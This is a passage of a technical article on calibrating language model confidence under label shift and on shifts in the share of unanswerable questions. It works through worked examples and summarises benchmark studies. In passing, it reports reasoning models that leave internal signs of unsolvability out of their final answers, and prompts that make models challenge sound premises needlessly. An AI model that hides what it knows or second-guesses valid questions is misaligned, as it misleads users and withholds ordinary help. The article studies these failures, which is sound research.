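Suppose the outcome is whether an answer is correct, which is often a poor choice but keeps the arithmetic simple. A well-calibrated model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, and its confidence is at least 0.5 on 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If accuracy falls to 60% in deployment, the weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for correct answers and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for wrong ones, so the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by 0.75/2 = 0.375. At confidence 0.8, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, so 60% of these answers are correct.

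| Confidence | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Share of source | Accuracy in source | Share of target | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 70% | 10% | 58% | 97% | 46% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.36 | 10% | 70% | 22% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

The model is now overconfident at every level, and its calibration error rises from almost zero to 0.13.

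On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, which in the example is log 0.375 ≈ −0.98. Platt scaling can add a constant, but temperature scaling can't, so it leaves a confidence of 0.5 at 0.5 when the correct value is 0.27.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The evaluator usually doesn't know the target accuracy but can see how confident the model is on ungraded target questions. Suppose 66% of the answers in logged traffic have a confidence of at least 0.5. If $a$ is the target accuracy, then

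$$0.66=0.9\,a+0.3\,(1-a),$$

so $a=0.6$, and the weights are 0.75 and 2. The algebra is the same as in the earlier correction for a grader's errors, with a confidence threshold in place of the grader.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of outcomes and call it black-box shift estimation. They use a confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction occurs with each true outcome. If $C_{ij}$ is the share of source cases with prediction $i$ and outcome $j$, and $\mu_i$ is the share of target cases with prediction $i$, the weights solve

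$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j=\mu_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

In the example, the two equations are $0.72\,w_1+0.06\,w_0=0.66$ and $0.08\,w_1+0.14\,w_0=0.34$.

The method works even when the model is biased or poorly calibrated, provided that the matrix can be inverted. Inversion is impossible if correct and wrong answers are equally likely to reach the threshold, as with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. If the two rates are close but not equal, as with a model that is usually confident whether it is right or wrong, the estimate is very noisy. With 1,000 graded benchmark answers and 1,000 ungraded target answers, the standard error of the estimated accuracy in the example is about 3.5 percentage points. It would be about 17 points if 80% of wrong answers reached the threshold instead of 30%.

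*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a regularised version, RLLS, for small samples. It penalises weights far from 1, which pulls a noisy estimate towards no change in how often each outcome occurs.

As with covariate shift, ungraded answers alone can't confirm the label shift assumption. In the example, the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell from 78% on the benchmark to 66% in the traffic. If the reliability curve stayed the same, as weighting by confidence alone assumes, the target accuracy would be 73% and the model would still be calibrated. Under label shift, the accuracy is 60% and the model is overconfident.

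### Expectation-maximisation

A confusion matrix based on one threshold treats confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. They start with the outcome frequencies in the source and repeat two steps:

1. Correct every target score with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the target frequencies.
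2. Average the corrected scores to get a new estimate of those frequencies.

This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for finding the parameters that make the observed data most likely. In the example, the estimated accuracy starts at 80%, falls to 73%, 68% and 64%, and settles at 60%.

Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each, then changed the mix in the test set. When the first class made up 10% of the test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average, and the confusion matrix method estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the EM estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given.

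They warned that EM could stop at a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

EM's more serious weakness is that it assumes the scores are calibrated. Suppose the model in the example is overconfident on the benchmark and reports 0.98, 0.90 and 0.45 instead of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.36. The confusion matrix still gives a target accuracy of 60%, because the same answers reach the threshold. EM converges to 75%, with weights of 0.94 and 1.23 instead of 0.75 and 2. Garg, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) that EM converges to the right weights if the scores are calibrated on the source and the confusion matrix can be inverted. With several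 outcomes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated, not only the highest one.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images under a strong shift. The table shows the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths, with 2,500 graded source images for calibration.

| Calibration of the scores | RLLS | EM |
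|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 |
| Temperature and a constant for each class | 4.66 | 3.16 |
| Separate multiplier and constant for each class | 4.07 | 0.89 |

EM performed worse than RLLS until the calibration included a constant for each class. The paper's own method, which updates the class frequencies one case at a time, had a lower error than EM in all four rows. For an outcome with two values, temperature plus a constant is equivalent to Platt scaling, so an evaluator who wants to use EM should first fit Platt scaling to graded benchmark answers.

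Another partial remedy is to start EM from the model's average score on source questions instead of the true source frequencies. For the overconfident model in the example, that average is 85%, and EM then gives weights of 0.78 and 2.20. These are much closer to the correct weights because EM no longer counts the model's usual overconfidence as a change in how often each outcome occurs. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, however, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere got better weights from the true class frequencies.

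### Calibration error without target labels

Once the weights are known, Popordanoska and colleagues can estimate calibration error on the target without grading any target answers. For an outcome such as correctness, their estimate of the accuracy in confidence bin $b$ is

$$\hat r_Q(b)=\frac{\hat w_1\times\text{share of source answers that are correct and in bin } b}{\text{share of target answers in bin } b}.$$

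In the example, 16% of all benchmark answers are correct and have a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying that share by 0.75 gives 12%. In the ungraded traffic, 20% of answers have that confidence, so their estimated accuracy is 12/20 = 60%. The evaluator then averages the distance between accuracy and confidence over the target answers, which gives the calibration error of 0.13. For tasks with many classes, Popordanoska and colleagues repeat this for each class and usually average squared distances.

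The formula combines graded source answers with the confidences observed in the target, so its result can be checked against the odds formula. If only 15% of the traffic had a confidence of 0.8, the formula would give an accuracy of 12/15 = 80%, while the odds formula would still give 60%. If chance can't explain a gap that large, the weights or the label-shift assumption must be wrong.

In their 2023 experiments on photographs, Popordanoska and colleagues made some classes rare in either the source or the target. The estimates came close to the true calibration error and improved with the true weights. RLLS worked best of the four weight estimators they compared.

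In their 2024 paper on LaSCal, Popordanoska and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with and without tumours. The source data had five tumour-free images for every tumour image, and they varied the target data from that same ratio to four tumour images for every tumour-free one. The estimates followed the true error throughout but became more variable as the shift grew. Estimates from samples of 1,000 images were too high, and the researchers suggest using about 4,000 for an accurate result, which is more than many language model benchmarks contain.

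LaSCal uses these estimates to choose a temperature. The researchers tested it on two sets of photographs, on Amazon reviews (predicting the number of stars) and on iWildCam (identifying animals in camera-trap images). Each target set had equal numbers of every class. The table gives the average calibration error across models, multiplied by 100. The errors are sums over classes, so they aren't comparable between datasets.

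| Dataset | No correction | Temperature fitted on source | EM with calibrated scores | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal clearly outperforms the other methods only on CIFAR-100. On iWildCam, a method designed for covariate shift did just as well, with an error of 14.67. The CIFAR-100 result also needs some caution because, as Popordanoska and colleagues noticed, LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than that of other methods. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1%. Those probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated class by class when all the classes are equally common, but they give the user little information about any image.

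### How errors grow in the correction

Podkopaev and Ramdas take a simpler route. They count the outcomes in each bin of the source and apply the odds formula to the counts. They also prove a bound on the error of the result. For an outcome with two values, let $e_P$ be the error in a bin's measured source accuracy and $e_Q$ the error in its corrected target accuracy. Then

$$e_Q\le 2\kappa\,e_P+\frac{\max_y|\hat w_y-w_y|}{\min_y w_y},$$

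where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The first term comes from the limited number of graded source answers and the second from errors in the weights.

The bound holds for any model and any distribution of inputs, but it is loose. With ten bins of 1,000 graded answers each, the guarantee for the source is that, with 95% probability, every bin's estimated accuracy is within about 6 percentage points of the truth. For the target in the example, where $\kappa$ is 2.67, this margin grows to 31 points, even if the weights are exactly right. Actual errors are usually much smaller. If the measured source accuracy at confidence 0.8 were off by three points, the corrected accuracy would be off by less than five. In a simulation where one class grew from 50% to 80% of cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones, and both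 gave nearly perfect calibration.

### Disease as the outcome

Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms or changes in a scan. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that many medical models are deliberately trained on more balanced data than the data they are used on. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study in which half the people have the disease. If a model calibrated on such a study gives a score of 0.8 to a patient in a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the true probability that the patient has it is about 7.5%.

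Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how changes in class frequency affect calibration in 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy. They calibrated on balanced data and tested on mixes in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, miscalibration generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling wasn't enough to prevent it. Fitting a temperature and a constant for each class, with the calibration images weighted by the change in prevalence, kept calibration error close to zero at all levels of imbalance tested. This method still worked when the researchers slightly altered the prevalences to imitate imperfect estimates. In the tasks with two classes, choosing the class with the higher corrected score reduced the error rate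 by 25% on average.

A hospital can also estimate outcome frequencies from its records or from epidemiological studies, which don't depend on the model, so it doesn't need the confusion matrix or EM. Godau and colleagues nonetheless found that only one of 53 publications using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The assumption can also fail in medicine, for example when a new scanner changes the images or a screening programme finds disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to see. Flores and colleagues also distinguish diagnosis from predicting future events. If age and smoking raise the risk of a heart attack, an older population will have more heart attacks because the inputs have changed, which is closer to covariate shift. Differences in how hospitals record diagnoses cause another problem. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer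 Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a case in which the target's annotation standard had no way to record one of the classes. The methods tested for estimating class frequencies didn't reveal this, and the researchers had to learn it from the dataset's documentation.

### Answer options as the outcome

A language model with a fixed classification task can face much the same problem as a diagnostic model. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that uses a model to sort customer messages. After a service outage, complaints rise from 10% of messages to 40%, but the mix of messages within each category stays the same. The odds of a complaint at any score are then six times as high, so a score of 0.6 for "complaint" is corrected to 0.9. A score of 0.2 is corrected to 0.6, so the correction can change the model's answer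 as well as its confidence.

A model that wasn't trained for the task has no training frequencies to start from, so Iqbal and colleagues use its average prediction on unlabelled examples instead. They tested Jev, the option-choosing model that Brom and Weigang studied, on five datasets, resampling the test examples so that only the class frequencies changed. Under a moderate shift, EM reduced Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on the other three datasets.

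These gains were small compared with the error Jev had before any shift. On hate speech, EM alone lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while calibrating the scores on labelled source examples before running EM lowered it to 0.071. So an evaluator with some labelled source data should fix the existing miscalibration first.

The results also depended heavily on the starting frequencies. On the financial data, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. When Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the true frequencies, every untrained model they tested on the financial and hate speech data had a worse ECE than with no correction. Jev also gave the right option a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset, and multiplying by a weight leaves those probabilities at zero.

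The letters in a multiple-choice test are usually arbitrary labels rather than meaningful outcomes, so a change in how often "A" is correct has nothing to do with the subject of the question. Manik and Wang found that A was always correct in one version of TruthfulQA. B, C and D never occurred as outcomes in that version, so the weights for those letters couldn't be defined.

### Correctness as the outcome

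Most questions to a chatbot don't share a list of possible answers, so the only outcome that can serve as a label for all of them is whether the model answered correctly. With that label, label shift requires the model's correct answers to have the same distribution of confidence in deployment as on the benchmark, and likewise for its wrong answers. Randomly deleting some of the correct answers from a benchmark would produce this kind of shift, but a change in what people ask rarely does.

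Harder questions, for example, change which errors the model makes and how confidently it makes them. Suppose accuracy in deployment is again 60%, but 45% of wrong answers have a confidence of at least 0.5, compared with 30% on the benchmark. Then 72% of all answers reach 0.5, and the confusion matrix gives an accuracy of 70%. If wrong answers were as confident as correct ones, 90% of all answers would reach 0.5, and the estimate would be 100% whatever the true accuracy. The estimate can also be too low. If harder questions lower the model's confidence in correct answers, so that only 75% of them reach 0.5, and the share for wrong answers stays at 30%, the estimate falls to 45%.

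A change in the share of answerable questions has a similar effect, because it can add a kind of error that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Even if label shift holds exactly for the answer options, it doesn't hold for correctness. In the flu example, the outbreak made "yes" answers more accurate and "no" answers less accurate at the same confidence. A correction based on correctness would multiply the odds of being correct by the same number for both answers, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

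*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a video model has seen enough evidence to answer a question, an outcome close to correctness. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on data like its training data, but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the original threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen on the new data. Label-shift estimation couldn't correct this because it uses the share of cases above the threshold, and the original threshold no longer separated the cases as it had before.

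The evaluator can look for such failures before grading anything. In the example, if the assumption holds, between 30% and 90% of target answers should have a confidence of at least 0.5, whatever the target accuracy. If 95% do, either the assumption is wrong or the excess is due to chance. Different thresholds should also give the same accuracy. On the benchmark, 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones have a confidence of at least 0.9. If 55% of target answers do, this threshold gives an accuracy of 75%, which contradicts the 60% from the threshold at 0.5. Agreement between thresholds is weaker evidence for the assumption than disagreement is against it, because different changes can produce the same spread of confidence.

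Graded target answers provide a more direct test. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) develops a method for checking a proposed correction as labelled outcomes arrive one at a time, for use when unlabelled data alone can't determine the size of the shift. In the example, label shift implies a target accuracy of 60% and an unchanged reliability curve implies 73%. A simple random sample of 100 graded answers would usually be enough to tell which is closer to the true accuracy.

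## When the share of answerable questions changes

Benchmarks usually contain only questions with known answers, but users also ask questions that have no known answer. If a model answers those just as confidently, its accuracy at each level of confidence will be lower in deployment than on the benchmark, even when the topics match. Answerable and unanswerable questions therefore act as separate groups, but topic labels don't distinguish them, and the evaluator often doesn't know what share of deployment questions are unanswerable.

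### Unanswerable questions and merely hard ones

A question can lack an obtainable answer for several reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer, as with "What was Shakespeare's favourite colour?"
- The question rests on a false premise, also called a false presupposition. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", include one that asks how power plants store current. They don't store it.
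- The question leaves out necessary context. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without saying what the dog weighs.

A question that only this model gets wrong is still answerable. For example, the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel is in print, even if the model can't produce it. Such questions lower the model's accuracy on the answerable group. If the evaluator counted them as unanswerable, that accuracy would be 100% by definition, and the evaluator would have to know which answers are right to find the group's size.

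Whether a question is answerable also depends on the system. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended. With web search, the same model could answer many of these questions, so the same log can have a higher answerable share for a product with search than for one without it.

### How the answerable share moves the reliability curve

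Suppose a model answers 15% of answerable questions and 5% of unanswerable ones with a confidence of 0.9. At this confidence, 96% of its answers to answerable questions are correct. The evaluator counts any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

If 90% of 1,000 questions are answerable, the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 135 answerable questions and 5 unanswerable ones. About 130 of these 140 answers are correct, or 93%. If only 60% are answerable, it assigns 0.9 to 90 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, and about 86 of these 110 answers are correct, or 79%. The model goes from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident at 0.9, although its behavior on each kind of question is unchanged.

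In general, let $p$ be the answerable share of the target and $a(s)$ the accuracy on answerable questions at confidence $s$. Let $f_A(s)$ and $f_U(s)$ be the shares of answerable and unanswerable questions that the model answers with that confidence. The formula for recombining groups, with an accuracy of zero in the unanswerable group, gives

$$r_Q(s)=\frac{p\,f_A(s)\,a(s)}{p\,f_A(s)+(1-p)\,f_U(s)}=a(s)\,\frac{pL}{pL+1-p},\qquad L=\frac{f_A(s)}{f_U(s)}.$$

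$L$ is how many times more often answerable questions receive that confidence than unanswerable ones. It is 3 in the example. The table gives the accuracy at confidence 0.9 for other values of $L$, with $a(0.9)$ still at 96%.

| $L$ | 90% answerable | 75% answerable | 60% answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 72% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 86% | 79% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| 30 | 96% | 95% | 94% |

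When $L$ is 30, the model so rarely gives unanswerable questions a confidence of 0.9 that even a large change in their number has little effect on accuracy at that confidence. When $L$ is 1, confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of question, and accuracy falls in proportion with the share of answerable questions. Calibration therefore carries over to the extent that confidence separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

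$L$ usually varies with confidence. Suppose the model is three times as likely to give a confidence of 0.3 to an unanswerable question as to an answerable one, so that $L$ is 1/3, and is right on 35% of the answerable questions at that confidence. Cutting the answerable share from 90% to 60% lowers accuracy at 0.3 from 26% to 12%. This is about the same drop in percentage points as at 0.9, but it more than halves the accuracy.

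An evaluator can measure $L$ on a test set that contains both kinds of question, but the set needs many unanswerable ones. If 150 of 1,000 answerable questions and 10 of 200 unanswerable ones receive a confidence of 0.9, the estimate of $L$ is 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 5.6. For a target with 60% answerable questions, accuracy at that confidence could then be between 68% and 86%. If none of the 200 unanswerable questions had received 0.9, the true share of unanswerable questions that do could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the evaluator could only conclude that $L$ is probably at least 10.

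A logistic regression that predicts answerability from confidence gives a smoother estimate. Dividing its predicted odds by the odds in the sample gives $L$, as with the classifier weights earlier.

### When pointing out the problem counts as correct

Yu and colleagues argue that a question with a false premise has a good answer, which is to correct the premise. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise treat abstention as the right response to an unanswerable question. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) applies a similar rule to FalseQA, a set of 4,730 questions, half of which have false premises.

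Under such a rule, some responses to unanswerable questions are correct. If $b(s)$ is the share of them that are correct at confidence $s$, the curve becomes

$$r_Q(s)=\frac{pL\,a(s)+(1-p)\,b(s)}{pL+1-p},$$

where $L$ now counts every response with that confidence, including corrections. If $b(s)$ equals $a(s)$, the answerable share has no effect on the curve.

In the set with 600 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, the model gives substantive answers to 20 of the unanswerable questions at confidence 0.9. Suppose it also points out the problem in 60 other unanswerable questions with the same confidence.

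| Treatment of the 60 corrections | Correct at 0.9 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 86 of 110 | 79% |
| Count them as correct | 146 of 170 | 86% |
| Count them as wrong | 86 of 170 | 51% |

An evaluator might accidentally count corrections of false premises as wrong, for instance by using a program that looks for a reference answer in every response. The evaluator also has to ask for confidence in the whole response, because a model may be 95% sure that a premise is false but give a low probability to any direct answer.

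Some responses address a false assumption and still go along with it. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied health questions from Reddit where a doctor had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering directly. In one case, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes and a red toe asked how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned her not to do it herself if the toe was red, then told her how to do it. Sambara and colleagues therefore grade separately whether a response addresses the false assumption and whether it goes along with it. Each grade would give a different reliability curve.

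A model that challenges more premises may also get worse at ordinary questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, graded responses from 1 to 5 on both kinds. For questions with false premises, 5 means a clear and well-explained correction. For sound questions, 5 means a direct answer without needless doubt. These average scores for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer follow from the score distributions they published:

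| Prompt | False premises | Sound premises | Equal mix | 13% false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question answering | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Tuned on questions with false premises | 4.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The tuned prompt is slightly better when half the questions have false premises, but much worse when 13% do, which is the share Wang and colleagues estimate for real use. They trace the problem to weak fact checking. Without reference texts, the model rejected 93% of the false premises in the cancer questions but accepted only 33% of the true ones (38 of 116). An evaluator who changes the prompt to improve $b$ therefore has to measure $a$ again.

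### Guessing on unknowable questions

ConfidenceBench has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" facts. One unknowable question is what colour a kiosk on a particular corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. A model cannot find this out, but one of the multiple-choice options is correct, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

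ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models three times each. On the unknowable questions, the models tended to state 25%, the value the prompt gave for random guessing, but the stronger ones were right far more often. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was badly overconfident on spatial and word questions, was slightly underconfident here. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% of the unknowable questions right. The models' better results suggest that some correct options were easier to guess than the benchmark intended.

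The underconfidence may depend on the answer options. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on these questions and is right 40% of the time. Its mean gap is −0.15, so adding more of them makes it look more underconfident overall. Without the options, it might guess the colour correctly only 10% of the time. The same stated confidence would then give a gap of +0.15, so the multiple-choice result would have the wrong sign for a chatbot that isn't given options.

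Better guessing can also worsen the Brier score. A model that always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.19 if it is right 25% of the time and 0.26 if it is right 40% of the time.

Refusals make the categories harder to compare. Because ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess at 25%, each refusal has an expected gap of zero and makes the model look well calibrated. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of questions. Across all models, most refusals were on the word questions, and most of those were because of copyright concerns rather than uncertainty.

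The models mostly stated 25% on unknowable questions, so $L$ was probably large at high confidence. But a question about the colour of a kiosk on a given day is easy to recognise as unknowable, while a false premise can be much harder to notice.

### How well confidence separates the two kinds

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the model's uncertainty about the first token, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these two values whether the question was answerable. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance.

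The table shows what these values would imply for $L$ if the scores for the two kinds of question followed bell curves of equal width. It gives $L$ at a score one standard deviation above the average for answerable questions, and the resulting accuracy when confidence is 0.9, 60% of questions are answerable, and $a$ is 96%.

| Questions | AUROC | Implied $L$ | Accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE: sound and false premises from Reddit | 0.50–0.58 | 1.0–1.4 | 58–65% |
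| SelfAware: answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources | 0.54–0.67 | 1.2–2.3 | 61–74% |
| Real and invented countries (one model) | 0.90 | 32 | 94% |

The models were less fluent on questions about invented countries, but about as fluent as usual on questions with real-world false premises. An evaluator who measured $L$ on invented countries would conclude that the answerable share hardly matters, even though it could matter a great deal for questions like those on Reddit.

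These figures may understate $L$ for stronger models, because the models Wagner tested answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable SelfAware questions correctly. For Gemma 2 2B, confidence in standardised units averaged 0.77 on correct answers, −0.23 on wrong answers to answerable questions, and −0.05 on unanswerable questions. At 28% accuracy, its average confidence was only 0.10 higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. If it answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly and the three averages stayed the same, the difference would be 0.72.

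In four of the five models, average confidence on unanswerable questions couldn't be distinguished from average confidence on ordinary mistakes. If the full confidence distributions also match, adding unanswerable questions has the same effect as adding ordinary mistakes. Label shift then holds with correctness as the outcome, and the odds formula from the previous section gives the right curve. Equal averages don't establish that the distributions match, but the evaluator can compare them on a labelled test set.

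### Abstention as a form of separation

When a model declines a question, it gives no answer to place on the reliability curve. Abstention can therefore raise $L$ even if confidence doesn't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions among those the model answers. If a model declines a share $R$ of unanswerable questions and a share $F$ of answerable ones, and its confidences have the same distribution over both kinds of remaining question, then $L=(1-F)/(1-R)$ at every confidence. Declining 70% of unanswerable questions and no answerable ones gives $L\approx3.3$.

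AbstentionBench measures $R$, which Kirichenko and colleagues call recall, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They tested 20 models from early 2025 or earlier. Recall ranged from near-perfect on a small set of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. No model was best on every dataset, and larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. A single value of $L$ for all unanswerable questions would hide these differences, so an evaluator needs separate shares for questions with missing context, false premises and unknown answers.

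Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. Training for reasoning raised accuracy but lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Sometimes the written reasoning contained doubt but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but often leave this out of their responses.

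Suppose recall falls from 70% to 53%. $L$ then drops from 3.3 to 2.1, and if 60% of questions are answerable, accuracy at confidence 0.9 falls from 80% to 73%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would show the gain in accuracy but not this loss of calibration.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports only modest gains from reasoning on questions with built-in assumptions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall without causing many more needless abstentions. Prompts to check premises can be less selective, and in Wagner's experiments one made a model challenge 57% of sound premises.

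AbstentionBench counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so its recall can't simply replace $R$ in the formula. An answer such as "probably Paris, but I'm not certain" belongs on the curve because it is a substantive answer with a confidence. The judge model that identified abstentions was also wrong on about 12% of a hand-labelled sample.

### How common unanswerable questions are in real use

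Wang and colleagues estimated what share of questions in WildChat, the public collection of chats used in several of the studies above, have false premises. They selected English messages ending in a question mark, and one researcher labelled them until 100 had a clear label. About 13% of these had false premises. With only 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%.

The labels are also uncertain. A second annotator checked each question and agreed with the first on 85%, so there were more disagreements than questions with false premises. If both annotators labeled 13% of questions as having false premises, they would agree on 77% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.34. The researchers also dropped questions they couldn't label without specialist knowledge, which may have removed some of the subtler false premises.

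Estimates from other sources vary widely:

| Source | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Wang and colleagues) | 13% | A false premise |
| Explain Like I'm Five (Yu and colleagues) | About 25% | A false premise, including a partly false one |
| The same forum, in an earlier study | 10% | A premise that the reply rejects completely |
| Natural Questions, a set of Google searches | Under 5% | A false premise by Yu and colleagues' definition |
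| Reddit's AskDocs (Sambara and colleagues) | 3% | A doctor corrects an assumption and redirects the question |

Much of the variation comes from definitions and filtering. Yu and colleagues get a higher share than the earlier study of the same forum mainly because they include partial rejections. They attribute the low share in Natural Questions to heavy filtering by its creators. Their 25% figure for questions about research papers is a share of 48 questions already known to be unanswerable, not of all questions.

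The AskDocs figure is surprisingly low, since Yu and colleagues expect false premises to be more common when laypeople ask about specialist subjects. But Sambara and colleagues included only cases where the doctor had answered a substantially different question, then removed those that depended on information outside the post. Their 1,103 questions, out of 33,090, are therefore a set of clear examples, not an estimate of how often patients are mistaken. A physician found one redirection among 60 questions that the software hadn't selected. If that rate is typical, the software missed about 500 redirections.

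Most of these figures leave out questions with missing context or no known answer, so they put an upper limit on the answerable share. An evaluator could estimate the total by running an answerability detector on logged questions and inverting its confusion matrix, but the estimate would be very noisy if the detector were barely better than chance. Labelling a random sample by hand is usually better, although the annotators' mistakes add to the sampling error.

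### Results when the share is only known within a range

Estimated accuracy rises with the answerable share $p$, so the ends of the range for $p$ give the lowest and highest estimates. If $p is between 75% and 95% and $a$ is still 96%, estimated accuracy at confidence 0.9 is 72% to 91% for $L=1$, 86% to 94% for $L=3$, and 95% to 96% for $L=30$.

Accuracy also rises with $L$, so the lowest accuracy comes from the low ends of both ranges and the highest from the high ends. If $L$ is between 1.6 and 5.6, as in the earlier example with 200 unanswerable questions, accuracy at 0.9 confidence is between 79% and 95%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at that level.

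The value of $L$ determines which measurement to improve. When the share of answerable questions, $p$, is about 80%, an error of one percentage point in $p$ changes the estimated accuracy by about 1 point if $L$ is 1, 0.4 points if $L$ is 3, and 0.05 points if $L$ is 30. If confidence clearly separates answerable from unanswerable questions, a rough value of $p$ is enough.

These ranges assume that substantive answers to unanswerable questions are always wrong. If the evaluator gives credit for corrections, $b$ has to be measured too. A higher answerable share then no longer raises the result if $b$ is larger than $a$.

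### Whether benchmark questions resemble those users ask

Both $L$ and $b$ usually come from a benchmark, so the estimate depends on the benchmark's unanswerable questions being like those in the target. They may not be, because of how they are made. For three of the AbstentionBench datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. This can leave "How many apples does he have left?" with no earlier mention of a person or apples. A user who forgets a detail, such as a dog's weight, usually still gives the others.

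Other benchmarks swap names in true statements. In a dataset that Wang and colleagues used, one question asks when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that such swaps can produce unnatural wording and may leave it unclear whether the new premise is false or just impossible to verify.

False premises in real questions are often subtler. Yu and colleagues examined 50 from Reddit and found that 22% were wrong about how facts relate, often about cause and effect, and another 22% were wrong about a property of something. One person asked how phones distinguish steps from random movements, but most random movements are too gentle for a phone to register as steps. People who searched the web without seeing the forum's most popular reply identified false premises only moderately well. About 43% of the errors Yu and colleagues analysed came from real ambiguity or disagreement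 over whether a premise needed correcting. The share of such questions counted as answerable therefore depends on the annotators' judgement.

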